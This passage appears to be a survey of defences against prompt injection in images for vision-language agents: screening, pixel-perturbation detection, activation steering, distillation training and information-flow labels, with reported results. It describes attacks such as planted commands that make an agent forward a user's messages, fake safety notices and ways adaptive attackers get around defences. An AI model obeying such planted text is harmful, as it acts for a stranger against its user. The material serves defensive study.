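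The transcript should go to the filter and not to the agent, because the agent may obey a transcribed command more readily than the same command in an image. A filter that is a language model could also be misled by the transcript.

Chang and colleagues compared several kinds of screening on an image-editing agent running GPT-4o. Some pictures carried misleading instructions, such as a different editing task, and others carried helpful notices, such as a warning that the picture was copyrighted. The table shows how often the agent's plan followed each kind of text, first with plain wording and then with the wording that made misleading instructions most effective on the undefended agent.

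| Screening | Misleading, plain | Misleading, strongest | Helpful, plain | Helpful, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 28.7% | 55.9% | 53.3% |
| Conventional OCR program | 2.0% | 2.0% | 34.0% | 29.0% |
| Transcription by a VLM | 2.4% | 6.0% | 70.7% | 74.3% |
| VLM filter that removes all instructions and warnings | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The filter stopped every misleading instruction but also discarded every helpful notice. Transcription by a vision-language model (VLM) kept more of the helpful notices, but it let through 13.8% of the misleading instructions with one of the other wordings.

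These figures don't include a false-alarm rate for pictures with ordinary text. That rate matters a great deal for infographics, which may contain phrases like "compare with last year" or "see the notes below" that are grammatically instructions but not attacks.

### Detecting altered pixels

A text filter can't find a perturbation that contains no words. The detector DE-FIVE (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) looks for perturbations in two ways.

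One part uses a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a mix of broad, gradual variations and fine, rapid ones. It calculates the ratio of fine to broad variation and how evenly the picture's energy is spread across the whole range. This part doesn't need access to the VLM.

The other part examines the VLM's visual encoder. It hides 99% of the picture at random, repeats this 50 times, and measures how the encoder's output differs from its output for the full picture. It then compares this difference with the average for 32 known malicious images. For prompt injections, the final score is

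$$S = 0.2\,S_{\text{Fourier}} + 0.8\,S_{\text{encoder}}.$$

Zhong and colleagues tested the detector DE-FIVE on images altered to change the tone or viewpoint of a model's answer, like those in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*. Its AUROC was 95.4% with LLaVA-1.6 and 94.9% with Phi-3. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen malicious image higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. With LLaVA-1.6, the Fourier part alone scored 86.5% and the encoder part alone 92.2%.

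A company can't work out from AUROC alone how many false alarms to expect, because that depends on the threshold it sets. Suppose a threshold caught 90% of malicious images and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones. If one image in 1,000 were malicious, about 98% of alarms would be false.

The injection test included only 25 harmless images, so one mistake would change the false-alarm rate by four percentage points. All 25 came from ImageNet, which consists mainly of photographs. An infographic has sharp edges and large areas of flat colour, so its mixture of fine and broad variation may be quite different from a photograph's. Zhong and colleagues also chose the 0.2 weighting because it gave the best results, so the reported score probably overstates performance slightly.

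### ARGUS: steering the model towards its user

The planted command may reach the model despite cleaning and screening. Lu and colleagues therefore looked for a difference inside the model between when it follows the user and when it follows the attacker.

Researchers gave a vision-language model (VLM) a question and a picture containing a planted command. They then supplied either the correct answer to the user's question or the answer the attacker wanted, and recorded the model's internal state at the last token. A simple classifier, called a probe, learned to distinguish the two cases with nearly 100% accuracy at most layers.

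A probe of this kind has a set of weights $w$ that define a direction in the model's internal space. Moving the internal state $a$ one way along that direction makes the model more likely to follow the attacker, and moving it the other way favours the user:

$$a' = a - s\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the push. The model got worse at its task when the push was too strong. Several directions could separate the two behaviours, so the researchers searched for a combination that best preserved correct answers.

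ARGUS uses these findings in three stages while the model writes its answer:

1. At an early layer, a probe checks whether the input contains a planted instruction. If it finds none, ARGUS doesn't steer the model.
2. At a middle layer, ARGUS pushes the internal state towards the user's instruction. It uses a fixed strength for the first token and only as much as necessary for each later one.
3. At a later layer, another probe checks whether the model is still following the attacker. If it is, the software replaces the answer with a refusal.

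The table gives results for Qwen2-VL-7B on 1,000 test pictures. The planted command asked the model to print a random string of characters.

| Defence | Planted command carried out | Correct answers, attacked pictures | Correct answers, clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 30.9% | 49.6% |
| Typed warning about prompt injection | 10.7% | 38.2% | 42.7% |
| Typed request to ignore instructions in the image | 31.5% | 24.5% | 49.4% |
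| Training to prefer the user's instruction | 2.3% | 41.1% | 40.7% |
| ARGUS | 0.1% | 46.3% | 49.6% |

Telling the model to ignore instructions in the image made it follow them more often. A similar prefix that Cheng and colleagues tested on other VLMs did not have this effect. Lu and colleagues suspect that this request draws the model's attention to the planted text. ARGUS stopped nearly all the attacks and added only about 3 milliseconds per image.

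The training commands came from a general collection of instructions and differed from those in the test, so ARGUS had not just memorised the attacker's wording. But every attacked picture had a block of black text on a white background joined to one side, and the clean pictures didn't. The first probe identified attacked pictures with 100% accuracy, but it may have learned partly from this layout. If so, it could wrongly flag a clean infographic because that also contains blocks of text.

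Later tests suggest that the probes don't transfer well to other tasks. In *Erase the Injected Region*, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied ARGUS to Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and tested it on ordinary school mathematics problems containing no attack. The version trained on pictures refused 82.9% of its answers at the last stage, and accuracy fell from 74.8% to 13.7%. They were developing a rival defence, and they approximated some of ARGUS's behaviour by applying its final check to answers generated earlier. Still, a refusal rate that high would make the defence unusable for an agent with varied work.

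A developer could remove the final check. In the original tests, the model then carried out 4.3% of the planted commands instead of 0.1%.

### ERASE: training the model to answer as if the command were blank

Hong and colleagues' own method, ERASE, changes the model in advance, so it needs no extra stages when the model is in use. It trains one copy of a model to behave as a second, unchanged copy would if the planted command were not there:

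1. The researchers take a picture with a planted command and make a second version in which a white patch covers the command. Everything else stays in the same place.
2. The unchanged copy, called the teacher, receives the version with the patch. The copy in training, called the student, receives the attacked version. Both receive the user's question.
3. The student writes an answer. At each token, the researchers compare the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to every possible next token.
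4. They adjust the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

If $x$ is the attacked input, $\bar{x}$ is the version with the patch and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, the training reduces

$$\ell_t = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid \bar{x}, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. At the start of training, it is zero wherever the planted command makes no difference to the next token's probabilities, so training on those tokens does not change the student. Where the command does make a difference, the student learns a useful alternative to obeying it from the teacher. Training a model only to refuse may also teach it to give up on the user's question.

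After training, the student reads ordinary pictures. It doesn't need to know where a command might be, and nobody has to cover anything up.

Hong and colleagues used Lu and colleagues' benchmark with commands to print a random string, then repeated the test with 75 more varied commands, such as to answer in another language or add an advertisement. The table gives the results for pictures, with partial obedience counted as obedience.

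| Model and commands | Obeyed, no defence | Obeyed, ERASE | Correct, no defence, clean | Correct, ERASE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, random string | 4.8% | 0.0% | 51.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, varied | 8.6% | 0.0% | 51.7% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, random string | 9.4% | 0.0% | 59.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, varied | 20.4% | 0.1% | 59.3% | 58.2% |

ERASE almost eliminated obedience to instructions in pictures, and the models answered about as well as undefended models given clean pictures. But the undefended models obeyed fairly rarely, so the test was not very demanding. SecOPD, a related training method designed for attacks in typed text, also reduced obedience to at most 0.1% on pictures. ERASE scored one to three percentage points higher than SecOPD on correct answers.

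A model can disregard a command and still give a worse answer because of it. To measure this, Hong and colleagues compared each model's next-token probabilities with and without the planted command. A score of zero means the command had no influence. On images, the smaller undefended model scored 1.16, ARGUS 0.27 and ERASE 0.003. The difference between disregarding a command and being unaffected by it was clearest for spoken commands in audio recordings. ARGUS blocked almost all of these, but its score was 5.15, not far below the undefended model's 6.26, and it answered only 33% of the users' questions correctly, compared with 60% for ERASE.

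ERASE had little effect on the model's other abilities. The smaller model's score on a test of reading text in images fell from 81.9% to 79.1%, a drop that would affect an office agent more than most systems.

The main doubt about ERASE is that, in both training and testing, the command occupied a strip added to the edge of the picture. A model could learn to ignore such strips without learning to tell the user's instructions from a stranger's. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that covering a command may remove useful information when the two overlap. On an infographic, the command could be part of a chart label or a sentence that also contains a number. The tests also gave the models no tools, so they don't show whether ERASE would stop a model from sending an unwanted email.

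### Text that an agent should heed

A model that ignored all instructions in images would be safe from written commands, but it would also ignore road-closure signs. Chang and colleagues call the difficulty of telling harmful instructions from useful ones "trust boundary confusion". The same words can be helpful or harmful depending on the scene; for example, a "turn right" sign may direct a car around a roadblock or off a cliff.

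To measure the problem, the researchers gave seven models pictures containing either a helpful notice or a misleading instruction, each of which conflicted with the user's request. The models had to plan either edits to a picture or the actions of a household robot. A helpful notice might say that a microwave was out of use, and a misleading instruction might tell the robot to drop what it was holding. The researchers counted a model as following the text if its plan was closer to the text than to the user's request.

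Most of the models could read the text in over 80% of cases, but few acted on the helpful notices. Chang and colleagues then divided the work among three calls to the same model:

1. An observer lists all the words and symbols in the picture without acting on them.
2. A judge receives this list, the user's request and some rules for the setting. It decides whether the text is helpful or misleading.
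3. A planner follows the text if the judge called it helpful, and otherwise ignores it and follows the user.

| Model | Misleading followed, before | Misleading followed, after | Helpful followed, before | Helpful followed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 0.7% | 65.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 0.7% | 45.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 98.0% |
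| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 38.0% |

Before the change, GPT-5 looked perfectly secure, but it also ignored more than 96% of the helpful notices. A test that included only attacks would have missed this failure.

Both the observer and the judge were necessary. With the observer alone, Gemini followed misleading text in 36.0% of cases, up from 5.5%, and Claude in 29.1%, up from 11.5%. One likely reason is that the observer's list turns the words into typed text. With the judge alone, both models ignored nearly all the helpful notices.

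The researchers also demonstrated the system on a robot arm. The robot moved a toy despite a handwritten warning about wet paint, but stopped and reported the warning when it used the system. The system also ignored an irrelevant phrase in a nearby artwork. These are individual demonstrations and give no success rate.

If the judge labels a notice helpful, the planner ignores the user's request completely, so a stranger who could pass off a command as a safety notice would control the plan. Chang and colleagues recognise that authoritative wording can influence these models much as it influences people. The system also uses three model calls instead of one, which could be too slow for driving. It was much weaker against perturbations computed for the Qwen model; these still succeeded in 34% to 56% of cases.

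The office agent faces a milder version of the same problem. A line on the infographic saying the figures are provisional should affect its answer, as should a request not to quote them before Friday, but a request to forward the employee's messages should not. The agent has to consider what an instruction would make it do and whether its writer has the authority to ask for that. It can't just check whether a sentence is an instruction, because the request about quoting is one too.

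### Attackers who know about the defence

All these results depend on which attacks the researchers tried. Let $s(a, D)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against defence $D$. A fixed test with $n$ attacks measures the average, while a persistent attacker looks for the best attack in a much larger set $A$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(a_i, D) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} s(a, D).$$

The gap between the two sides can be very wide, as it was for Claude Opus 4.7 when Chen and colleagues used an automated search instead of plain instructions.

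If none of 1,000 attacks succeeds against a defence, the true success rate for similar attacks is probably below 0.3%. That estimate doesn't apply to other kinds of attack, or to attacks that someone writes after studying the defence, and running more trials of the same kind doesn't change this.

| Defence | Attacks in the main tests | Test of an attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| DiffCAP | Perturbations | Yes, by its developers |
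| Screening and the three-call system | Prepared wordings and perturbations | None reported |
| DE-FIVE | Perturbations | None reported |
| ARGUS | Commands in a text block beside the picture | None reported |
| ERASE | Commands in a text block beside the picture | None |

Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP against an attacker who had full knowledge of the defence and could use perturbations twice as large as those in the earlier table. With DiffCAP, LLaVA's caption score fell from 122 on clean pictures to 115 under their most thorough attack, and its accuracy on TextVQA fell from 25% to 22%. These results are encouraging, but they come from only 100 pictures per dataset.

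These tests are also hard to do well. An attacker normally computes a perturbation by tracing how each pixel affects the model's output. DiffCAP makes this tracing unreliable because it adds random noise and uses an automatic rule for when to stop. A defence can therefore look strong because the attacker's calculation failed, even though a successful perturbation exists. Fu and colleagues used standard approximations to get around this, but a better approximation might produce a stronger attack. They note that earlier purifiers, built on older generative models, were vulnerable to attackers who knew how they worked.

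Chang and colleagues argue that their three-call system is harder to defeat because an attacker must mislead both the observer and the judge. That is plausible, but both are calls to the same model and may share its weaknesses. Lu and colleagues argue that outsiders who lack the model's weights would find ARGUS difficult to bypass. An outsider can still try many versions of a command and see which work, as the attacker did in Chen and colleagues' search.

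Pictionary, which draws untrusted text as an image, faced a harder test than any of these defences against written commands, and its protection held up on some models but not others. ERASE's protection could vary just as much between models. Its near-zero rates are good evidence that it resists commands in a strip beside a picture, but they would not justify letting the office agent send mail without another safeguard.

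## Which defences work on the whole pipeline?

Software around a model can stop a planted instruction from triggering an action even when the model has been misled. It records where data came from and checks that record before any sensitive tool call. In several 2026 tests, no attack got past such checks, but the protected agents often completed fewer tasks. The checks also don't prevent wrong answers that trigger no action.

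A company that takes this approach assumes the office agent may obey the stranger's sentence on the infographic, and limits what the agent can do next.

### How a label follows the data

Information-flow control is a long-established method in computer security. Software labels data, works out a label for anything made from that data, and checks the labels before allowing certain actions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain how this works for AI agents in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*.

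The simplest label has two values, trusted and untrusted. If $z$ is made from $x$ and $y$, its label is

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y,$$

where $\sqcup$ picks the less trusted of the two. An answer based on the employee's question and a stranger's web page is therefore untrusted. The rule ignores the wording of the page, because untrusted data can do harm without being copied. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes this as a difference between influence and content. For example, a planted sentence could change the address on an email without appearing anywhere in it.

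A second kind of label lists who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read anything made from both.

Kolluri and colleagues describe two rules for sensitive tool calls:

- Trusted action. The agent may make the call if it has read only trusted data when it decides to do so.
- Permitted flow. The agent may send data if every recipient is already allowed to read it.

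A tool that sends data can satisfy either rule. Under the second rule, a stranger's sentence could still cause an unwanted email between colleagues, but it could not cause confidential data to be sent to an outsider.

Language models make labels spread quickly. Any part of a model's input can affect any part of its output, so the software normally gives the output the least trusted label in the input. Once the office agent has read one untrusted infographic, everything it writes or decides for the rest of the session is labelled untrusted too.

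### Separating the planner from the reader

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a way to keep untrusted content out of the model that makes the decisions. The design has three parts:

- A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted content.
- A quarantined model reads untrusted content, but has no tools.
- A controller, which is ordinary software, stores the quarantined model's output in named variables and shows the privileged model only the names.

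If the employee asks for a summary of the infographic, the privileged model instructs the controller to have the picture summarised and to display the result. The privileged model never receives the picture or the summary. The controller may pass it an answer from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "advert", because the controller can check that the answer is on the list.

Two years later, Google DeepMind's CaMeL fixed a flaw in this design. Willison (2025) illustrates the flaw in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An instruction planted in the notes can't add a step to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The assistant then carries out the plan unchanged and sends the document to the attacker.

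In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program before the system reads any untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program and tracks which sources each value came from. If an address came from untrusted notes, for example, a policy can require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything to it.

A plan written in advance can't change in response to what the system reads. Microsoft's FIDES is more flexible because it plans one step at a time and lets the planner open a variable, but opening one makes the planner's context untrusted. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) keeps CaMeL's advance plan and checks it before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a map of possible steps and checks every path against rules, such as that no message goes to an untrusted recipient. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as feedback and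 tries again. The map simplifies loops, so the check can reject some safe plans.

Agents that operate a computer are harder to protect this way, because they normally look at the screen before every action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with branches for whatever might appear, while a separate VLM looked at the screen. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo's text-based tasks.

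Foerster and colleagues report that the design retains up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently those that an unprotected agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved. The protected agent solved 62 of them with five attempts at each, but only 31 on the first attempt. A planted instruction can't add a step to these programs, but a misled image reader can still select the wrong branch of an approved plan.

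### What the protection costs

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) compared CaMeL with their own system, ELBA, on recent models. An ELBA agent acts by writing programs in Haskell. This language lets software reject a program before it runs if the program would take a forbidden kind of action. Unlike CaMeL's quarantined model, an ELBA sub-agent that has read untrusted data can still call tools, but only those that the data's source is allowed to influence.

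The table shows how many of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks each system completed with no attack under way. All the tasks were text-only.

| Model | CaMeL, policies off | CaMeL, policies on | ELBA, policies off | ELBA, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

With the policies switched on, CaMeL completed about two-thirds fewer tasks and ELBA about 40% fewer. But ELBA took about three times as long to run.

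Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA's policies by simulating the worst case, in which a sub-agent that reads a planted instruction always receives it as its task. They did this because every model resisted all of AgentDojo's standard attacks even with the policies off, which left no effect to measure. With the policies off, 16% to 42% of the simulated attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With the policies on, none of 735 succeeded on any model.

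Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons of this kind make labels look too expensive. An unprotected agent completes more tasks in a benchmark partly because nobody has to approve its actions, whereas many real products ask the user before each consequential step. They therefore measure

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ approvals}}{\text{all tasks}}.$$

On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask for approval before every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without any approval. FIDES completed 50.1%, because it has to ask only when a call breaks a policy. Kolluri and colleagues' own agent, Prudentia, completed 59.1%. It has access to the labels and policies, so it can take them into account when planning.

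With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and FIDES 75.7%, but Prudentia needed about half as many approvals.

These approval counts come from experiments with no human participants. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would approve every legitimate action and stop every attack. But in 2023 Willison expected that users would soon click "OK" on everything. If he is right, labels may help mainly by keeping approval requests few enough that people read them.

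### What happens to a label when the data changes form?

A label describes where data came from, so it should stay the same when text becomes an image or an image becomes text. But the conversion tool usually returns a new file or piece of text with no link to the original.

An image generator returns only pixels, which don't show whether part of the request came from an untrusted source. The software that calls the generator therefore has to record which request produced the image and give the image that request's trust label. If an image editor works from a chart taken from another source, the result must also inherit the chart's label.

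An OCR program returns plain text, which can lose any sign that it came from a picture. In October, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) proposed a defence for this step, decode-time provenance binding, in *Agentic AI Defense*. It addresses attacks in which an ordinary-looking image hides an instruction that has no effect until a tool extracts it.

The agents in their study reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. The defence sits in the layer that handles these calls:

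1. When a tool $t$ turns inputs $I$ into an output $p$, the layer gives the output a label. If $D$ is the list of tools that extract encoded or concealed content, including OCR programs, then
$$\ell(p) = \text{untrusted} \iff t \in D \ \text{ or } \ \ell(i) = \text{untrusted for some } i \in I.$$
2. The layer signs the label with a secret key that the agents never receive. An agent that changes the label or the content invalidates the signature.
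3. The layer keeps its own record of lineage, meaning which outputs came from which inputs and which untrusted outputs have entered each agent's context.
4. Before a sensitive call, such as sending mail, the layer consults that record. If anything behind the call is untrusted, it blocks the call.

The layer never examines the instruction's wording, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack. Even if the full instruction reaches the agent, it cannot trigger a sensitive call.

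Yocam and colleagues tried 24 attacks, all of which succeeded without a defence. A keyword scanner and a pattern-matching program each let through 15 (62.5%). The binding stopped all 24, as did a simpler system that tracked labels without signing them.

The signature and the separate record matter when one of the agents has been compromised. The researchers removed each part of the defence in turn and tried three kinds of attack:

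| Part removed | Ordinary attack | Agent presents a genuine label from unrelated data | Agent sends a forged label to another system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| "Untrusted" marking | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Signature | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Layer's own record | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Check before sensitive calls | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |

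The test used only one cover picture and one small model. The 24 attacks differed mainly in ways designed to get past text scanners, and the binding ignores wording, so running them was close to repeating one test 24 times. The reasoning behind the rule is better evidence, but it holds only if every tool call and every message between agents passes through the layer. When Yocam and colleagues left an extraction tool off the list, the attack succeeded.

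A strict rule also blocks legitimate work. One of the three ordinary tasks in the study was to pay an invoice whose number an OCR program had read, and the layer refused the payment. The researchers then added an audited approval path, in which a person or a policy can mark a specific extracted value as trusted and the layer logs the decision. Completion rose from two of the three tasks (67%) to all three. The layer still blocked the attack, because the attacker could not grant the approval.

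### Following the label on the infographic

Yocam and colleagues tested only the step from image to text. Their rule can also be applied to the infographic, from the first web page to the office agent:

1. The reporting agent fetches web pages. The rule as written marks only the output of extraction tools, so the company has to add its web-reading tool to the list. The pages are then untrusted.
2. The reporting agent writes a summary of the pages, which inherits their label.
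3. A language model turns the summary into a request for a picture. The request is untrusted too, even if the model has reworded every sentence.
4. The image generator draws the infographic. The generator may be another company's service that knows nothing about labels, so the software that called it has to attach the request's label to the returned file.
5. The software saves the infographic in the shared folder and stores its label elsewhere, together with a fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents. If someone edits or replaces the file, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the software should treat the new file as untrusted.
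6. The office agent opens the infographic. Its VLM reads the pixels directly, so there may be no extraction tool to trigger the rule. The label has to come from the stored record, or from a general rule that every picture the agent opens is untrusted.
7. The office agent's context is now untrusted, and the layer checks any sensitive call it tries to make.

If the label disappears at step 4, the infographic looks like the company's own work. An agent following a rule to trust files from the company's shared folder would then also trust the stranger's sentence.

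The agent can still do useful work with an untrusted infographic. The table compares an ordinary agent under the trusted-action rule with a design like CaMeL, in which a planner chooses the steps before any component opens the image.

| Task | Ordinary agent that has read the infographic | Separate planner |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the employee last year's growth figure | Allowed | Allowed |
| Email the figure to a colleague the employee named | Needs approval | Allowed if the policy requires only a trusted recipient |
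| Email the figure to an address printed on the infographic | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| Carry out a list of tasks printed on the infographic | Each sensitive task needs approval | Can't be planned in advance |
| Forward the employee's messages, as the planted sentence asks | Blocked unless someone approves it | Never becomes a step in the plan |

The second row shows the benefit of separating the planner. The employee chose the action and the recipient, and the picture supplied only a number. The ordinary agent has already read the stranger's sentence, so the software can't tell whether the employee's request or that sentence led to the email. The permitted-flow rule would still let the ordinary agent send the email if the colleague may already read everything in the agent's context.

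### What watermarks and content credentials establish

Two other kinds of provenance are easy to confuse with these labels. Google DeepMind's SynthID is a watermark, an invisible pattern that a generator adds to the pixels of its pictures. If a matching detector finds the pattern, that is good evidence that a system using SynthID made or altered the picture. A picture without the pattern may still be machine-made, because other generators may not add it and heavy editing can damage it.

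Content credentials are signed records attached to files, under a standard from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A record can list the tool that made the picture, later edits and the source files used. Software can check who signed the record and whether the picture has changed since. A screenshot of the picture normally does not include the record.

Suppose the infographic carries both a watermark and a signature, along with the stranger's sentence. The detector finds the watermark because the generator drew the whole picture, including the sentence. The signature is valid because nobody has changed the file since it was signed. Neither check shows who first wrote the sentence or whether an agent should follow it.

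A signature is more useful when the signer has authority over the task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed technical documentation, or code changes from a known maintainer, might justify looser limits on an agent. The image service or the company would sign the infographic, but a stranger wrote the sentence in it. If an agent trusted any file with the company's signature, it would give the stranger's words the company's authority.

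Any text stored in these records is also just more data for an agent to read. Yocam and colleagues note that if a tool extracted a hidden watermark, their layer would label it untrusted, as it would any other concealed content.

### When everything becomes untrusted

The reporting agent works entirely from web pages, so every summary and chart it produces is untrusted, as is anything later made from them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the extreme case label explosion, where every piece of data has every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. It suggests recording how much each source contributed to an output instead of only whether it did. That would make more data usable, but the software would rely on an estimate of influence that could be wrong.

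*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the strict labels and gives the agent ways to continue. The agent can start a temporary branch of itself to read untrusted material. The branch may return only values in a form fixed beforehand, such as a number within a range or a choice from a list, never free text. The software then discards the branch's transcript, so the main agent never reads the untrusted material.

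For the infographic, a branch could read the picture and return only one growth figure. The stranger's sentence couldn't reach the main agent, because it isn't a number. But it could still make the branch return a wrong figure, so the company has to decide whether to trust the result. If the company doesn't trust it, the figure keeps its untrusted label when it reaches the main agent.

Across two benchmarks and three models, none of the attacks succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks. Those runs repeated 44 task designs, so they cover fewer than 1,320 distinct situations. On one of the benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of its tasks, compared with 56.5% without the branches and 35% without APPA's suggestions for resolving a blocked call. No attack succeeded in either case, so these features mainly help the agent finish its work.

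Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten tasks. An agent that reads the email without endorsement needs ten approvals, while one endorsement covers them all. But the user then vouches for the whole email. Likewise, an employee who endorsed the infographic after glancing at its charts would also mark the planted sentence as trusted.

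The audited approval path in Yocam and colleagues' system has a similar weakness. It gives each tool result a single label, so approving a full transcript of the infographic would approve every line in it. An extraction tool that returned only the figure in question would be safer.

### When labels get lost

If an employee downloads the infographic, sends it to a client and later receives it back in a slide deck, the company's record no longer matches the file. The safe response is to treat any unlabelled file as untrusted. This protects the agent but causes more data to be treated as untrusted, because the company's own documents also lose their labels when they leave the company.

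Organisations that cooperate can send a signed label with a file. Yocam and colleagues use a signature based on a secret key that both sides must hold. As an alternative, they suggest a public-key signature, which the recipient can check but not forge. The recipient would still have to trust the sender's labelling, and the sender would keep the full record of lineage.

A label can also disappear inside a company when one agent describes the picture to another through a channel that the layer doesn't monitor. In *SafeFlow*, Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026) built a system that carries labels across a whole group of agents. It holds back irreversible actions, such as sending data outside, until it has checked the entire chain of messages and tool calls that led to them.

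On four sets of harmful tasks, SafeFlow cut the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%. The agents still completed 88.9% to 92.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 93.6% to 96.5% without it. SafeFlow reduces task completion much less than CaMeL does, but it also gives weaker protection. A language model assigns many of SafeFlow's labels by interpreting the requests, and it can misjudge them. When the researchers disguised the harmful requests with known jailbreak methods, up to 32.3% succeeded. The attacks were all text, so the study doesn't show how reliable the labels would be if the instructions passed through an image.

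### Harm that involves no blocked action

Yocam and colleagues state that their defence protects the agent's actions but not its summaries. If the stranger's sentence makes the office agent misreport a growth figure, the defence does not block the answer, because the agent is always allowed to answer questions. The employee may then make a bad decision, or type the wrong figure into an email that the software treats as the employee's own words.

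The label can still help if the software shows it to the employee. The software could display beside the answer that the figure came from an infographic based on outside web pages, with a link to the original source. This doesn't correct the figure, but the employee would know what to check before relying on it.

Labels help even less against flattering photographs. Every hotel's pictures carry the same "untrusted" label, so the agent can't use the labels to avoid a misleading picture, and a strict rule would require approval for every booking.
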